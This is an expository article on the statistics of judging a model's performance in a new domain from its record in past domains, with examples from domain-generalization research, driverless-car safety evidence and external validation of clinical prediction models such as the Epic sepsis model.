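Suppose a tumour classifier has met its accuracy target at four hospitals, none of which supplied training data. A classifier that fails at half of all hospitals would still produce the same record about 6% of the time. At 95% confidence, four successes rule out only failure rates above 53%, and it takes 59 successes in a row to bring that limit below 5%. Testing more slides at the same four hospitals doesn't lower the limit. These figures assume that the next hospital comes from the same population as the past ones.

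### Past domains as a sample

The usual way to reason about the next domain comes from Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2011), in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*. They wanted to automate a laboratory task in which a specialist picks out one type of cell from tens of thousands in a patient's blood sample. Cells vary from patient to patient, so each patient is a domain. Blanchard and colleagues assume that chance operates at two levels. It first draws $n$ domains from a meta-distribution $\mu$, and then draws examples from each domain:

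$$P_1, \dots, P_n \sim \mu, \qquad (X_{ij}, Y_{ij}) \sim P_i.$$

The next patient is another independent draw from $\mu$. Although $\mu$ is unknown, the past domains are a random sample from it, so ordinary statistics apply with each domain treated as one example.

Some calculations need only the weaker assumption that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of the same results was equally likely. Independent draws from one meta-distribution, which leave-one-domain-out validation also assumes, are always exchangeable.

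### What a given number of domains can establish

If the results are exchangeable and there are no ties, each of the $n + 1$ domains is equally likely to be the worst. The chance that the next one is worse than everything before it is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n + 1}.$$

After five hospitals, the chance that the next one has lower accuracy than all of them is one in six, and it takes 19 hospitals to bring that chance down to 5%. The result holds for any spread of accuracies, but it doesn't limit how much worse the next hospital could be.

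Suppose instead that each hospital counts as a success or a failure by a standard fixed in advance, such as 75% accuracy. If the hospitals are independent draws and the classifier fails at a proportion $p$ of the population, it will succeed at all $n$ with probability $(1 - p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For large $n$ this is roughly $3/n$. A limit of 5% requires 59 hospitals if none fails and 93 if one does.

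The accuracies themselves contain more information than a count of failures. Suppose they were 86%, 84%, 80%, 78% and 72%, with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If accuracies in the population follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next hospital is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{n}} = 80 \pm 2.78 \times 5.48 \times 1.10,$$

or about 63% to 97%. Here $t$ comes from Student's distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for having estimated the spread from only five values. On the same assumptions, the chance that the next hospital falls below 75% is about 23%.

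A confidence interval for the mean would be much narrower, at 73% to 87%, but it estimates the average accuracy across hospitals, not the accuracy at the next one. The assumption that accuracies are normally distributed is also doubtful. If a shortcut works at most hospitals but occasionally reverses, a few hospitals will have very low accuracy, which five ordinary results would not reveal.

The table compares the three calculations for different numbers of domains. The last column assumes that the sample mean and standard deviation stay at 80% and 5.5 points.

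| Past domains | Chance that the next is the worst yet | Upper limit on failure rate if none failed | Prediction interval for the next accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% | 61–99% |
| 5 | 17% | 45% | 63–97% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% | 67–93% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% | 68–92% |
| 59 | 2% | 5% | 69–91% |

The prediction interval hardly narrows after ten domains, because a longer record gives a more precise estimate of the variation between hospitals but doesn't reduce it. Even if we knew the whole population of hospitals, the interval would still run from 69% to 91%.

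### More examples don't replace more domains

If the true accuracies vary between domains with standard deviation $\sigma$, and we test $m$ examples in each of $n$ domains, the variance of the average accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{p(1 - p)}{nm},$$

where $p$ is now the overall accuracy. More examples per domain shrink only the second term. With $\sigma$ at 5.5 points and $p$ at 80%, testing 100 slides at each of five hospitals gives a standard error of 3.0 points. Testing 10,000 slides at each lowers it only to 2.5. Testing 100 slides at each of 50 hospitals lowers it to 1.0, with a tenth as many slides in total.

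The same limit applies to training. Blanchard and colleagues bound the difference between a model's average error on the training domains and its expected error on a new one. One term of the bound shrinks as each domain supplies more examples. The others are proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training domains, so halving them takes four times as many domains.

### Doing well on most domains

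A developer could aim for the best average over domains or the best result in the worst case. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that a good average can hide terrible results in some domains, while preparing for the worst case makes a model too cautious. They propose a goal between the two. If $R$ is a model's average loss in a randomly drawn domain, they look for the model with the smallest $t$ such that

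$$\Pr(R \le t) \ge \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the model should keep its loss below $t$ in 90% of domains. EQRM fits a smooth distribution to the losses on the training domains and trains the model to lower that distribution's 90th percentile. The distribution extends beyond the worst loss observed, which allows for a higher loss on the next domain.

EQRM was tested on camera-trap photographs, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table gives the loss, so lower is better.

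| Training method | Average | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

On the worst tenth of cameras, ordinary training had at least 3.6 times the loss it had on the median camera, and the average loss does not show this gap. EQRM reduced the loss on the bad cameras, and the highest $\alpha$ gave the best result on the worst one. This last result depends on few cameras, though, and a random sample of 48 has a 62% chance of containing none of the worst 1%. The test cameras may also not be a random sample, since Eastwood and colleagues note that WILDS test domains tend to be harder than the training ones.

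Eastwood and colleagues also prove that a model's estimated quantile is close to the true one, given enough data. More examples per domain make the estimate of the loss in each domain more accurate, but only more domains make $\alpha$, the share of new domains in which the model should meet its target, accurate. A developer who trains on a few domains with $\alpha = 0.9$ may get a model that meets its target in far fewer than 90% of new ones. Without an assumption about how losses are distributed across domains, it takes 29 domains to be 95% confident that the worst loss observed is at least as high as the 90th percentile. They say that the four or six domains in the DomainBed datasets they used are too few for a meaningful comparison of quantiles.

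### When the same domains helped to choose the model

The limits above apply to a model that was fixed before anyone tested it on the $n$ domains. Suppose a supplier tries 20 classifiers and keeps one that succeeded everywhere, perhaps by luck. To be 95% confident that no classifier with a failure rate above 5% has slipped through, the supplier needs enough domains that

$$20 \times 0.95^n \le 0.05,$$

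which takes 117 instead of 59. With 1,000 candidates it takes 194.

Training a model amounts to choosing from infinitely many candidates, so counting them no longer works. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) replaces the count with the domain shattering dimension. Its definition uses an error threshold $\tau$ and a margin $\alpha$ (unrelated to the $\alpha$ above). A class of models shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some model in the class has an error below $\tau - \alpha$ on every domain in one group and above $\tau$ on every domain in the other. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

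For two hospitals, this means the class contains a model that works at both, one that works only at the first, one that works only at the second, and one that fails at both. A model's success at one hospital then gives no assurance about the other. If the domains are so similar that a model with low error on one can't have high error on another, $d$ is at most 1.

Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that some model in the class does well on every domain. The learner picks the model whose worst error over the $n$ observed domains is lowest. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the proportion of new domains on which this model's error exceeds $\tau$ is then at most of order

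$$\frac{d \log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

They also prove that no learner can do much better, although the proof uses a slightly larger family of domains and a somewhat stricter threshold. The number of domains needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

The learner's use of worst-domain error matters because minimizing average error can select a different model. In one of the paper's examples, a model has 30% error on every domain, and another has no errors on half of the domains and 50% error on the rest. Ordinary training on pooled data selects the second model because its average error is 25%, but that model exceeds a 30% error target on half of new domains.

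A hospital can't use the formula to work out how many sites it needs, because the formula leaves out a constant factor and, as Dwork, Hu and Shao acknowledge, $d$ is generally difficult to compute. They prove that $d$ is at most of order $v \log(1/\alpha)$, where $v$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is. For a large neural network, that limit can be far higher than the number of hospitals in the world. The result is more useful for showing that a short record can be enough when domains are similar enough that success in one nearly guarantees success in another.

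### When nothing connects the next domain to the past

In *Rural Readiness*, Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026) let an adversary choose all the past and future domains, instead of assuming that they come from a common population. Their motivating example is a rural clinic that wants to use a diagnostic tool developed by research hospitals. With the domains chosen this way, no method can guarantee a low error at the clinic, so they aim for something weaker.

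When domains are not drawn from a common population, the value of a track record depends on which models it rules out, not on its length. Each past domain eliminates the models whose error there exceeds a limit $\beta$, and the learner must produce a model that does about as well on the new domain as the worst model that remains. If every past hospital stained its tumour slides dark, a classifier that uses cell shape and one that uses the stain will both remain, so the learner is only guaranteed to do about as well at a new clinic as the stain classifier does. A hundred more hospitals that stain their tumour slides dark would eliminate neither classifier, but a single hospital that stains them differently could eliminate the stain classifier.

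Suppose at least one model has an error of $\alpha$ or less on all $k$ past domains. Up to logarithmic factors, the learner then needs this many labelled examples in the worst case:

$$\frac{\beta}{(\beta - \alpha)^2} \cdot k\,\big(v + \log(1/\delta)\big).$$

If survivors may fail on a proportion $\gamma$ of the past domains, $1/\gamma$ replaces $k$. With 200 hospitals and $\gamma = 5\%$, that cuts the requirement to about a tenth. However, the set of survivors is larger, so the guarantee is weaker.

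When the domains do come from a meta-distribution, the saving still applies to labelled examples, but the number of domains must grow with the domain shattering dimension, as before. *Rural Readiness* also finds that, in the worst case, a labelled sample from the new domain doesn't reduce the number of examples needed from the old ones until it is large enough to learn from by itself.

### Many small random shifts

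A more optimistic model assumes that shifts come from many small accidents. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, give the example of research teams that follow the same protocol to try to replicate a study. Small, unintended differences make each team's data slightly different in every respect.

In their model, the new domain is the centre, and each old domain is a random distortion of it. They divide the possible data into many regions that are equally likely in the new domain, and multiply the probability of each region by a random weight. If we then measure any quantity $f$ on $m$ examples from an old domain, its average varies around the true value for the new domain with variance of approximately

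$$\left(\frac{1}{m} + \eta^2\right)\text{Var}(f),$$

a form given by Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*. The number $\eta^2$ is the strength of the shift. More examples reduce $1/m$ to almost nothing, but $\eta^2$ remains.

For the five hospitals with a spread of 5.5 points around 80%, $\eta^2$ is about 0.019. However many slides one of those hospitals supplies, they estimate accuracy at the new hospital no better than about 53 labelled slides from the new hospital would. If the five hospitals' shifts are independent, all of their slides together are equivalent to about 270 slides from the new hospital. This assumes that the five hospitals' accuracies are centred on the new hospital's. If the new hospital is one more random draw, as in the meta-distribution model, its own deviation from the average adds error, and the slides from all five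 are equivalent to only about 44. A small local test can therefore measure accuracy better than a large record from elsewhere, even though *Rural Readiness* found that a small local sample doesn't help much with training in the worst case.

The shifts may also be correlated. If every pair of old domains has a correlation of $\rho$, averaging over $n$ of them is as good as averaging over

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

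independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, ten hospitals count as 1.8, and no number of hospitals counts as more than two. Jeong and Rothenhäusler found correlations of this kind in gene activity from 44 human tissues. They treated each tissue as a domain and measured how strongly 1,000 random pairs of genes varied together. For one pair of tissues, these measurements followed a line with an $R^2$ of 0.71, while for another pair it was 0.02.

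Because the same $\eta^2$ applies to every quantity, one can estimate it from many measurements even with few domains. If the model is right, differences between domains should look like sampling noise inflated by a constant factor. Zhang and Rothenhäusler found roughly this pattern in sales records from ten stores.

The pattern is less likely when a shift has one large cause. A new stain changes the colour of every slide but not the cells themselves, so its effect on a classifier depends on how heavily it relies on colour. Shift strength estimated from hospitals that share a stain would greatly underestimate the next shift if it involved a new stain.

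### Records of safe operation

Engineers faced a similar problem with aircraft and nuclear plants before machine learning became common. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed how little a history without failures can establish about extremely reliable software. Suppose a system has completed $r$ operations without a failure, and before that we considered every failure probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the operations are independent and have the same failure probability, the chance that the next $f$ will also succeed is

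$$\frac{r + 1}{r + f + 1}.$$

When $f$ equals $r$, this is close to one half. A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has about an even chance of running another year without a failure, if its record is all we know.

The formula gives absurdly low odds for an airliner. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more over its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000. From these numbers, the formula puts the chance of 100 million flights without a failure at about one in 100,000. Yet the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million flights, and regulators had certified it on far less evidence.

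The paper argues that certification doesn't have to cover the whole lifetime at once. At first, regulators need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the next six months. If those flights go safely, they become evidence for a larger fleet over the following six months. Evidence from how the software was built may also give regulators some confidence that it contains no dangerous faults at all.

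For example, suppose an assessor is 90% sure that there are no such faults, and makes the most pessimistic assumption about the failure probability if there are any. After 1,000 safe test flights, the chance of no failure is at least 99.6% over the next 100 flights, 97.4% over the next 1,000 and 92.7% over the next 10,000. It never falls below 90%, however many more flights follow. If those 10,000 flights are also safe, the chance of no failure over the following 10,000 is at least 97.5%.

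Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini worked out this approach for driverless cars. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how a company deploys in stages and, at each stage, calculates a lower limit on the chance of operating without failure over a limited period ahead. The early stages still expose some people to a poorly measured risk, but the small fleet keeps their number low. The calculation also needs a prior belief based on something other than the record. Nobody could be 90% sure that a neural network never makes a mistake, so the belief would have to be that its rate of dangerous mistakes is very low.

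### Driverless cars in a new city

Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers in the United States, where road accidents killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. With no deaths at all, 95% confidence takes

$$\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every mile and that miles are independent of each other, so it doesn't apply if the cars move to a different city.

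Suppose a company has driven those 275 million miles, divided equally between five cities, without a death, and now plans to enter a sixth. The record supports the claim about human drivers for the five cities on average. The 55 million miles in each city only rule out death rates there above 5.4 per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate. Even if all five cities were known to be safe and were a random sample of cities, the upper limit on the proportion of unsafe cities would be 45%, because that limit depends on the number of cities sampled, not the number of miles driven.

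*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors often either reuse all of the old evidence or throw it away, and proposes giving it partial weight instead. In the paper's example, the same car drives in the same city, but the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one of every 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one of every 1,000 summer scenarios.

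After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this claim is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises this minimum to 89.9%. Across the example as a whole, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, up to a limit set by the assessor's beliefs about how the seasons compare. These figures are the lowest that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give, so they are cautious if the beliefs are right. But the difference in difficult scenarios doesn't by itself justify the 90% figure. A company moving from a dry city to a snowy one could hardly claim that the new conditions are no worse.

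The record must also include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can stop a car from carrying out a dangerous plan. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. If the log combines both types in one count, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when trying to use the data cautiously.

### When the next domain is not like the past ones

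All the limits that assume past and future domains come from the same population fail if the two are selected differently. A company that enters the easiest cities first will have a record that overstates how well it will do in later ones. WILDS has the opposite bias because its shifts were chosen to be harmful. Suppose a model has succeeded in 59 domains, but 20% of future domains are of a kind that never appeared among them. The 5% limit then applies only to the other 80%, and the model's overall failure rate could be as high as 24% if it fails in every domain of the new kind.

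Eastwood and colleagues admit that the assumption of independent domains is "rarely true in practice", since hospitals share funders and service providers. They suggest choosing 100 American hospitals at random, training on their data and then deploying to all the others. Random selection makes the chosen hospitals exchangeable with the rest, even when many of them share service providers. The result applies only to hospitals that were on the original list, under the conditions at the time of the test.

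Changes to the model also break exchangeability. Suppose a classifier fails at three of the first ten hospitals that use it, and its developers retrain it on data from all ten until it succeeds at every one. If they report ten successes out of ten, the upper limit on the failure rate appears to be 26%. But the next hospital, unlike those ten, won't be in the training data. The results from before retraining give a limit of 61%. That may be too pessimistic if retraining has improved the classifier in general, but only results from hospitals outside the training data can show that it has. The same problem affects a driverless car that receives monthly software updates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues hold the car's software fixed in their example and leave updates to future work.

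The world can change too, even if the model and the method of selection stay the same. The accuracies in the earlier example were 86%, 84%, 80%, 78% and 72%. If the hospitals joined in that order, one a year, accuracy fell every year, which would happen only once in 120 times if the results were exchangeable. A straight line fitted to the results falls by 3.4 points a year and predicts about 70% for the sixth hospital, with a 95% interval from 64% to 75%. The chance that the sixth hospital's accuracy is below 75% is then about 97%, compared with 23% when we ignored the order. Five results are too few to establish that the decline will continue in a straight line, but readers can't see the decline at all if the supplier lists its hospitals alphabetically, without dates.

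## Prediction models in hospitals

Medicine has some of the longest track records for prediction models, because researchers often test the same model at one hospital after another. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) found 94 such tests of Logistic EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. Its AUC ranged from 0.90, which is excellent, to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. With this much variation, one good result at a new hospital is weak evidence about the next, although some models have held up much better.

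### Discrimination and calibration

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the population that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on new patients, usually from another hospital or a later period. Both can measure discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model separates patients who will have an event from those who won't. Its usual measure is the AUC, which medical researchers also call the c-statistic. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match the actual ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event.

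A model can keep one and lose the other. The AUC compares a random patient who has the event with a random patient who doesn't, so it doesn't depend on how common the event is. Calibration does. If only the frequency of the event changes, from $p_0$ to $p_1$, each patient's true odds become

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{p_1/(1 - p_1)}{p_0/(1 - p_0)}.$$

*A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare* (2023) describes a real case involving the RACA score, which estimates the chance that a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. The score was developed from a German registry in which 43.8% of patients' hearts restarted, compared with 8.2% in an Asian population. By the formula, a patient in the Asian population with a predicted chance of 50% would have a true chance of about 10%, even though the AUC would be the same.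 The two populations also differed in other ways, such as how often someone witnessed the arrest, but researchers did have to reset the score's baseline.

The reverse happens if the patients change but the risk for any given patient stays the same. The predicted risks can still be right, but the AUC falls if the new patients are more alike, because they are harder to tell apart. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) therefore predicts that discrimination will vary more for models that forecast later events than for models that diagnose a present disease. Only 16 of its 1,170 validations tested diagnostic models, so it had little data to check this.

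### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic gave its AUC as 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

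Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise, so 0.63 and Epic's figures measure success at different tasks. The difference between them is therefore not only the effect of a new hospital. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic disputed the study.

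The timing of the predictions also mattered. In a later Michigan study, which HealthITAnalytics described, the AUC was 0.62 when the researchers counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had already recognized the illness. The model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent skill probably came from the clinicians' own suspicions. Like the chest tube in X-rays of collapsed lungs, antibiotics are a useful clue wherever clinicians treat patients promptly, so testing the model the same way at more hospitals might never have exposed the problem.

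*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure matches the one from the stricter Michigan analysis, so part of this range seems to come from differences in how researchers ran the tests.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems.

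| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are correct at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites of its own, and only one of the four new results falls within that range. This isn't surprising, because if sites are exchangeable, a new result has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of three earlier ones.

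The ranking of the two versions was more stable across sites than either version's accuracy. The second version beat the first at all four sites, while the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The alert threshold did not transfer between hospitals. Michigan caught 60% of cases with a threshold of 14, and would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model does better where more patients arrive with sepsis, because sepsis that begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict.

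Every site had fine-tuned the second version on its own past patients, so Wong and colleagues can't tell how it would perform without that step. They also had to exclude some patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model gives no reliable score for them. At Michigan, the excluded patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

### Predicting who will respond to treatment

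Sepsis models kept some predictive skill when moved from one hospital to another. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) found that models predicting whether people with schizophrenia will respond to antipsychotic drugs had almost no skill when moved to a new trial. The study used five international trials with 1,513 patients in total. Moving a model between these trials should have been easy, because they all used the same symptom scale, measured outcomes after four weeks and collected similar data on each patient at the start. One trial enrolled adults in their first episode of illness, two enrolled adults with chronic illness, one enrolled older adults and one enrolled teenagers.

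For each trial, Chekroud and colleagues trained a regression model on 217 variables, including symptoms, psychiatric history and blood tests, to predict which patients would be in remission at four weeks. They measured balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 0.50.

| Test | Average | Range | Results above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
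| Other patients in the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Most of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 was due to overfitting, not a shift. The first 12 points were lost within the same trial, because the models had fitted chance patterns in their training patients. Moving to another trial lowered the score by only 6 more points, but that was more than half of what remained above guessing. Training on four trials instead of one didn't help. The results were similar for other definitions of recovery and for random forests.

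Chekroud and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the data may have lacked the factors that determine recovery (such as social circumstances), or outcomes may depend on how each trial recruited and treated people. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, since models did little better when applied from one trial to another very similar one.

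The study is good evidence that a model's success on its training patients is a very poor guide to its success on others, and that a modest cross-validation score can disappear in a new trial. It can't show what would happen to a model with strong results in its first trial, because none of the five models had them. One trial was also small, with only 99 patients.

### Does one validation predict the next?

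Large reviews can answer this better than single cases. Wessler and colleagues collected 2,030 external validations of 1,382 cardiovascular models published between 1990 and 2015. Researchers had never externally validated 58% of the models. For the rest, Wessler and colleagues measured the change in discrimination as

$$\frac{(\text{AUC}_{\text{validation}} - 0.5) - (\text{AUC}_{\text{development}} - 0.5)}{\text{AUC}_{\text{development}} - 0.5}.$$

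On this scale, a fall in AUC from 0.77 to 0.73 is a 15% loss, and a fall to 0.5 is a 100% loss. The median loss was 11%, and 81% of validations found a lower AUC than the model's developers had. The next table shows six of the ten models with the most validations.

| Model | Patients | Validations | AUC in development | Middle half of validation AUCs | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic EuroSCORE | Heart surgery | 94 | Not reported | 0.67–0.80 | 0.48–0.90 |
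| GRACE | Acute coronary syndrome | 53 | 0.83 | 0.73–0.84 | 0.60–0.95 |
| STS (valve) | Heart surgery | 51 | 0.81 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.45–0.85 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | Arrhythmia | 45 | 0.61 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.45–0.93 |
| CHADS2 | Arrhythmia | 37 | 0.82 | 0.61–0.68 | 0.51–0.87 |
| ICH score | Stroke | 27 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.69–0.94 |

Performance figures from a model's development could be very misleading. CHADS2 looked far better than CHA2DS2-VASc at first, but their median AUCs in later validations were 0.65 and 0.66, respectively.

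Wessler and colleagues conclude that a good or poor result in one validation doesn't reliably forecast later ones. They don't report a correlation between validations, but their figures for all ten models allow a rough estimate. The models' median AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.064. Within a single model, the spread of the middle half implies a standard deviation of about 0.078 between validations, if the AUCs follow a normal distribution. The correlation between two validations of the same model is then

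$$\frac{0.064^2}{0.064^2 + 0.078^2} \approx 0.4.$$

With a correlation of 0.4, the better of two models in one validation would also be better in the next about 63% of the time. Averaging over many past validations would raise the correlation with the next result, but never above $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. Small samples explain only part of the variance between validations of the same model. A validation of the median size, with 68 events among 861 patients, has a standard error of about 0.04, which would account for roughly a quarter of that variance.

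The estimate may be too high for a hospital choosing between two models for the same condition, because some of the difference between these ten comes from some conditions being easier to predict. It may be too low for a hospital that looks only at validations on patients like its own. Clinicians on Wessler and colleagues' team judged how similar each validation population was to the original one, using features such as the treatment, the period and whether patients were in an emergency room or already admitted. The median loss was 4% for closely related populations, 9% for related ones and 17% for distantly related ones. However, only 7% of the validations they judged were on closely related populations.

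Models lost about 10 percentage points less when validated in the article that introduced them than when validated by unconnected researchers. Adjusting for other differences, such as how similar the populations were, reduced the gap to 5.5 points, which could be due to chance.

A lower AUC doesn't always mean a model has got worse. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) tested 104 models on patients from clinical trials, and the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. To separate the causes, they calculated the AUC each model would have had in the trial if all its predicted risks had been correct. They attribute about half of the fall to the trial patients being more alike, and the rest to errors in the models.

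They also asked whether using the models would help patients. For a decision to treat everyone whose predicted risk is above $t$, the net benefit is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \cdot \frac{t}{1 - t},$$

where $N$ is the number of patients. At a threshold of 10%, for example, nine unnecessary treatments cancel out one necessary one. Gulati and colleagues tried thresholds from half to twice the average risk. For 91% of the models, there was at least one threshold at which using the model was worse than simply treating everyone or treating no one. Adjusting the models to the new patients greatly reduced this risk.

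Some more recent results are encouraging. *Saga* (2026), a model that forecasts the course of cancer, lost only about 0.03 on each of three measures at new medical centres. When its developers left out one centre at a time, its AUC for predicting whether the disease would progress averaged 0.849, with a standard deviation of 0.021 between centres. If AUCs are normally distributed across centres, about 95% of them would fall between 0.81 and 0.89.

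*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) found an average AUC of 0.86 both across all studies and among the 241 that validated models at another site or time. Individual models may still have performed worse at a new site or time, because the two averages cover different sets of models. More than 98% of the variation between studies came from something other than sampling error.

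### Is any model ever "validated"?

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that nobody should call a model externally valid, however well it has performed.

Patients vary between places. One model that predicts COVID-19 deaths had an average AUC of 0.77 over 24 cohorts, and the 95% prediction interval for a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. Calibration was much less certain. The interval for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths was 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might have about a quarter of the deaths the model predicted, or nearly twice as many.

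A model's measured performance also varies with the patients being compared. A network that detected hip fractures in X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, pain and other characteristics, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Nearly all of the network's skill depended on information about the patient and how the hospital handled the case, which could easily change at another hospital.

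The third is that everything changes over time. An analysis of 317,292 heart operations in Britain and Ireland followed EuroSCORE from 2001 to 2011:

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Actual mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |

The AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed that the model had come to predict almost three times as many deaths as occurred.

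Van Calster and colleagues accept that good and consistent results from tens of varied, recent sites would be "important and reassuring", but say they still couldn't guarantee success at the next one. No evidence about the future can guarantee it, so this isn't a reason to ignore a long record. Their examples are a better reason to stop treating validation as a test that a model passes once. The examples also show that a record of good AUCs doesn't establish that the predicted risks will be accurate.

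### Testing at the hospital that will use the model

*All models are local* (2023) proposes replacing external validation with recurrent local validation. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before relying on it, and repeat the test while the model is in use. Testing locally avoids guessing whether the hospital resembles earlier ones, and repeated tests can catch drift like EuroSCORE's. Wong and colleagues also recommend local testing for the sepsis model.

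The main difficulty with validation is getting enough data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the less common outcome group. Emory's six hospitals saw 1,880 sepsis cases in two months. But a small hospital with 4,000 encounters a year, and sepsis in 2.2% of them as at MetroHealth, would see only 88 cases a year. It would need more than a year to collect enough cases for one minimal test, and longer for rarer conditions. By then, its patients and practices might have changed.

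Repeated tests are also harder to interpret once clinicians act on the predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and treatment then prevents half of the expected events. Only 15 patients have the event, so the model seems to predict twice the true risk. If the hospital lowered the model's predictions to match, it might stop treating patients like those who had benefited. Running a model silently before launch avoids this problem because nobody sees its predictions.

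Results from elsewhere can make local tests cheaper. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) plans a test of a COVID-19 model in London. It treats British regions as exchangeable and uses results from the other regions to predict the model's performance in London. A standard method gives a sample size of 425 patients for estimating the ratio of actual to predicted events and 359 for estimating the AUC. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) calculates how much a further sample is expected to improve decisions in a new population. A hospital could weigh that improvement against the cost of collecting the sample.

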